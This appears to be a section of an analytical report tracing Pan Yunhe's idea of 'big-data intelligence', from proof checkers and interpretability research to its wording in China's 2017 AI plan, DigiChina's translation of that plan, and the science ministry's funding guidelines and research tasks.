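Wang Meng, Wang Zhongqing and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that traditional knowledge stores are expensive to build, often incomplete, and cannot generalise the way language models do. Their China Computer Federation meeting report, *新一代知识工程* (New-generation knowledge engineering), presents the stores as a way to reduce invented answers and make reasoning easier to follow. It describes the field as moving from purely symbolic systems to combinations of symbols and language models.

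### Checking proofs

Mathematics provides better evidence for combining machine learning with explicit rules. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and rules of logic written by people. A language model can generate a proof, and the checker can reject it even if it looks convincing.

A proof checker can also guide learning. Wu and colleagues present DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a Chinese mathematical model from 2024, as an extreme case of a network that stores knowledge in its parameters. But its developers also trained it by having a checker accept or reject its attempted proofs, which made successful kinds of attempt more likely. Explicit rules therefore shaped what the network learned, which the "but" rule for film reviews largely failed to do.

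By 2026 this combination worked on a very large scale. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff finished the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

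This supports the general idea that explicit rules make learned systems more reliable. It supports big-data intelligence less directly, because people wrote the checker's logic rather than mining it from data. One step in AlphaProof's training came closer to what Pan had in mind, when a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements that a machine can use. But this reversed his order, because a general language model came first and produced the explicit statements. Medicine and city planning, two of Pan's main applications, have no equivalent of a proof checker. Software can check whether a treatment recommendation agrees with a stored guideline, but not whether the guideline is right for the patient.

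### Explanation is still hard

Pan's complaint that deep networks are hard to explain has held up better than his complaints about labels and generality. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a language model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. But their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing.

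Nine years after Pan raised the problem, researchers had solved only part of it. Their approach tries to read the knowledge a network already holds, whereas Pan wanted to build explicit knowledge in from the start. A stored fact can show what information a system had available, but it doesn't prove that the network used that fact to reach its answer.

### Pan on large models

The survey that Pan co-wrote appeared online in December 2024. It keeps the central claim of big-data intelligence, that learned models need explicit knowledge. But while the 2016 plan was to turn data into knowledge and build intelligent behaviour on it, the survey starts with a capable language model and uses knowledge to correct its faults. Pan and his co-authors also proposed having large models work with smaller specialised ones, and having models improve one another over time. They reviewed other groups' methods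 and ran no comparison of their own, so the survey is better evidence of what Pan now favours than of whether it works best.

In September 2025 Pan put more emphasis on specialised large models. According to GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe, former Executive Vice President of the Chinese Academy of Engineering* (2025), he said that they were becoming more important and that their developers had to solve hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. The concern fits his long-standing interest in engineering, where an invented number could do damage.

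In GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025), a brief published the same day, Pan also proposed a route to general AI in which developers build mature specialised models first and then train them together into a general one. He thought this might be more natural than starting with a general model and adapting it to particular fields, because people become specialists before they become generalists.

The comparison with people is doubtful. People learn to speak and pick up much of their common sense years before they train as engineers or doctors. The leading general language models of the past few years developed in a similar order, with broad training on text first and specialised training later. Pan's opposite route might still suit companies that hold good data in one field.

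## What place did the concept get in China's 2017 AI plan?

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an AI plan that listed big-data intelligence first among the basic theories and described it in words close to Pan's own. But the State Council also gave machine learning a separate entry, and attributed to it two benefits that Pan had expected from adding knowledge.

### From the Academy to the State Council

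The most detailed account of the plan's origins comes from Wu Fei, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University who has often written with Pan. His lecture slides, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (2019) (Interdisciplinary convergence drives innovation in AI), give this sequence:

- July 2015: Pan discussed AI 2.0 with Zhou Ji, then president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Xu Kuangdi, a former president.
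- 21 December 2015: the Academy approved a study of China's AI 2.0 strategy, with Pan in charge.
- 22 March 2016: the study began in Beijing. Leaders advised the team to "lay eggs along the way", meaning to produce useful results before the research was complete, so the team decided to write to the government at once.
- Mid-May 2016: the team proposed a major national research programme called "China AI 2.0".
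- 17 July 2016: the team met in Shanghai to hear the central leadership's written response.
- July 2017: the government published the plan. A leading group on science reform, the State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, had all reviewed it.

Pan led two of the study's seven groups, one on big-data AI and one that combined the results. Four other groups covered the remaining directions on his list, and one covered applications. The proposal went to the government about seven months before his article appeared in *Engineering*, so officials probably first encountered the idea in the proposal.

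This is a participant's account, written after the proposal had succeeded, and it does not identify who drafted the plan. Pan also co-wrote *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2020), an article about the plan whose 15 authors had been involved in it at various stages. This confirms that he took part, but not that he wrote any particular sentence of the plan.

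The plan opens with the statement that the rapid development of AI will profoundly change human life and the world. Wu's slide on the Shanghai meeting includes the same line, with "AI technology" in place of "AI". Both could come from the leaders' response, but Wu made the slides in 2019 and may have copied the plan. The match between Pan's article and the plan's research section is better evidence of Pan's influence.

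### The Chinese wording

The State Council's 2017 plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, refers to "new-generation AI" and never uses the name "AI 2.0". Much as Pan did, it attributes the new stage to the mobile internet, big data, sensor networks and strong social demand, but it also adds supercomputing and brain science. It names five priorities that correspond to his five directions, beginning with "big data-driven knowledge learning" (大数据驱动知识学习).

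The plan's main text on basic theory sets the goal of going "from big data to knowledge, and from knowledge to decisions" (从大数据到知识、从知识到决策). Pan's 2016 path also went from data to usable knowledge, but it then led to "intelligent behavior", which is broader because a decision is only one kind of behaviour.

Box 1 of the plan lists eight basic theories. The first entry, on big-data intelligence, covers five subjects:

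- new AI methods that combine data-driven and knowledge-guided approaches (数据驱动与知识引导相结合);
- cognitive computing centred on natural language, images and graphics;
- deep reasoning and creative AI;
- decisions made with incomplete information;
- data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI.

The first subject states Pan's central idea in almost his own terms. The last fits his definition less well, because it mentions data but not knowledge. The main text likewise calls for a "data-driven" model with language understanding at its core, and for progress in learning without labels. With hindsight, this describes a large language model better than a knowledge graph, although nothing in the plan suggests that its drafters foresaw such models.

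Many English-speaking readers know the plan through DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which four China specialists produced within two weeks of the plan's release. *Full Translation* renders the opening subject as "new data-driven and knowledge-driven AI methods". This omits "combining" (相结合), so readers could take the phrase to mean two separate families of methods and miss what was distinctive about Pan's proposal. "Knowledge-driven" also loses the sense of 引导, which means to guide or steer.

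The English version also translates "knowledge learning" as "cognitive learning", which removes the word "knowledge" from the first of the five priorities. It translates "general AI" (通用人工智能) as "common AI", which hides that the State Council placed research on general AI under big-data intelligence.

### Machine learning as a separate entry

The plan divides its eight theories into two groups. The five that match Pan's directions have clear applications and are meant to remove bottlenecks in current technology. The other three, advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing, might change the field's basic approach.

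The State Council's plan made highly explainable AI that generalises well a goal of advanced machine learning (高级机器学习), to be reached through better learning methods, including systems that adapt and learn by themselves. Pan had given explainability and generalisation as his reasons for combining learning with knowledge. The box entry lists statistical theory, learning from few examples, reinforcement learning and several other methods, but no knowledge graphs or written rules.

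The drafters may have doubted that explicit knowledge was the main remedy, or they may have grouped existing research communities under convenient headings. The second explanation is plausible because the boundaries between the headings are loose. For example, learning without labels appears under big-data intelligence in the main text and under machine learning in the box.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018), the Ministry of Education restored the connection Pan had made between these ideas. It told universities to develop models that are easy to interpret and generalise well, "making it possible to move from data to knowledge and knowledge to decision-making". However, the ministry also kept advanced machine learning as a separate subject.

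In a one-sentence summary of the plan in his January 2018 editorial, Pan named seven of its eight basic theories, with big-data intelligence first, and left out advanced machine learning. He may have been shortening the list, but the omission makes the plan look closer to his own scheme than it was.

### The goals for 2020 and 2030

The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, China was to make important progress in the theory and core technology of all five directions, with big-data intelligence listed first. The 2025 goals call for breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously, but don't name the directions. For 2030, the State Council wanted major breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence, autonomous intelligence, hybrid intelligence, swarm intelligence, and other areas", in DigiChina's translation.

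The 2030 list omits big-data intelligence and cross-media intelligence, though "and other areas" could cover both. The plan gives no reason for the change. The drafters may have expected these two to mature early and become ordinary technology, while brain-inspired computing would take longer. The funding record suggests that the government did not mean to drop big-data intelligence after 2020, because the science ministry was still naming it first in 2022.

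### Knowledge graphs with billions of entities

A second box lists eight technologies, and the first, the knowledge computing engine, again matches Pan's programme. The Zhejiang group had already begun to build one, KS-Studio. The engine was to find entities and relations, recognise concepts, predict missing attributes (such as the year a company was founded), model how knowledge changes over time, and keep acquiring knowledge automatically. It was to produce a knowledge graph covering several billion entities, drawn from many subjects and from text, images and other media. The medical graph CMeKG had 1.56 million triples in 2019, so it would be more than a thousand times smaller even if every triple had introduced a new entity.

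The State Council set a target for the graph's size but none for its accuracy. In a graph of two billion entities, a 1% error rate would leave 20 million faulty entries, far more than experts could check by hand. Size is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to whether a doctor or an official could safely act on the contents.

The plan also proposes uses for the concept outside research. These are online education based on big-data intelligence, knowledge computing engines for business, and decision engines that would help government officials assess policies, anticipate risks and respond to emergencies.

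### Money and research topics

The plan organised research funding as "1+N". The "1" was a new national project for AI theory and shared technology, and big-data intelligence and knowledge computing engines came first in its description. The "N" stood for AI research in other state programmes, such as those on brain science, supercomputing and smart cities. The "1" is the part of the plan closest to the national research programme that Pan's team had requested.

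The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the project and invited applications through published guidelines. The first set, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), says the work will centre on "five major directions", with big-data intelligence first. The ministry repeated this in its guidelines for 2020, 2021 and 2022, though by 2022 it had cut two other phrases from the same statement of aims.

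| Guidelines | Planned state funding (million yuan) | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 |

These four rounds total about 2.4 billion yuan for all of the project's AI research. No task in the 2018 or 2020 guidelines has "big-data intelligence" in its title, so it is impossible to say how much of the money went to the concept. The ministry grouped tasks under theory, shared technology, chips and applications, and Pan's ideas are spread among them.

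The concept's influence is clearest in a 2018 task to build a "domain knowledge learning and computing engine". The task description repeats much of the plan's wording on knowledge engines, but now calls for turning data into knowledge and knowledge into "services". The ministry wanted a working system in one or two specialised fields that could answer questions at least as well as the average professional. Pan's 2016 article lacked this kind of test. However, because the test compares the system with people, a language model with no knowledge graph could also pass.

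A 2020 task on financial risk comes closest to combining the two halves of Pan's definition. Researchers were to build a knowledge graph of stocks, bonds, futures, companies and people, automatically generate readable rules from it, and predict risks using both data and knowledge. In a graph of about 100 million nodes, the software had to follow at least four links in under a second on average. It might go from an account to its owner, to a company the owner runs, to that company's guarantor, and to the guarantor's debts. The ministry also required the system to be explainable but, unlike for speed, did not specify how to measure that.

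The medical task for the same year had a similar weakness. It called for software that would extract a knowledge graph, including causes and effects, from clinical records, clinical guidelines and research papers, and use it to assist doctors. The graph had to cover more than 90% of clinical knowledge and support inferences that were more than 95% accurate. But the task's guidelines don't define what counts as all clinical knowledge, so different teams could reach 90% by counting different things. The requirement to try the system in at least five leading hospitals and ten local clinics was more useful.

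Another 2020 task applied the approach to society, calling for software that would collect public information from 100,000 sources in more than 20 languages, build a knowledge graph with tens of millions of nodes, and warn of "social risks". The 2017 plan had already presented AI as a way to detect changes in public psychology and maintain social stability. If the graph mistakenly linked a person to an event, the error could affect somebody who had no way to see or correct it, and the task set no target for the error rate.

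The 2020 guidelines also kept explainability largely separate from knowledge graphs. In the first theory task, the ministry listed familiar faults of neural networks, including their need for many labelled examples and their lack of explainability. It proposed designing networks inspired by brain circuits to address these faults. Another task assigned explainable machine learning to researchers born in 1980 or later.

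### Pan's own grant

In their 2021 paper on multiple knowledge representation, Yang, Pan and colleagues credited grant 2020AAA0108800 to the National Key R&D Program, which the 2017 plan places in the "N" group. Judging by the grant number, however, the money appears to have come from the "1".

Dalian University of Technology's *A New Generation of Neural Network Model* (2019) records a project numbered 2018AAA0100300, which is similar to the number of Pan's grant. It has the same title as the first theory task in the 2018 guidelines. If numbers of this form belong to the new AI project, then Pan's grant probably did too. This inference rests on one matching case, and the funding line in Pan's paper gives no project title that could settle it.

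### How far the phrase travelled

The concept had less influence on industrial policy. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the industry ministry's three-year action plan, issued in December 2017, lists four main tasks: smart products, core components, intelligent manufacturing and support systems for industry. The targets are for products a company could make and sell, such as Chinese-English translation software that is more than 85% accurate. A firm could meet that target with any method, including a network trained on data alone.

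Big-data intelligence therefore lasted mainly as a heading for state-funded research. The 2022 guidelines predate OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November, so they can't show whether the phrase remained in use after the shift to large language models, whether in the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" policy or the 15th Five-Year Plan.
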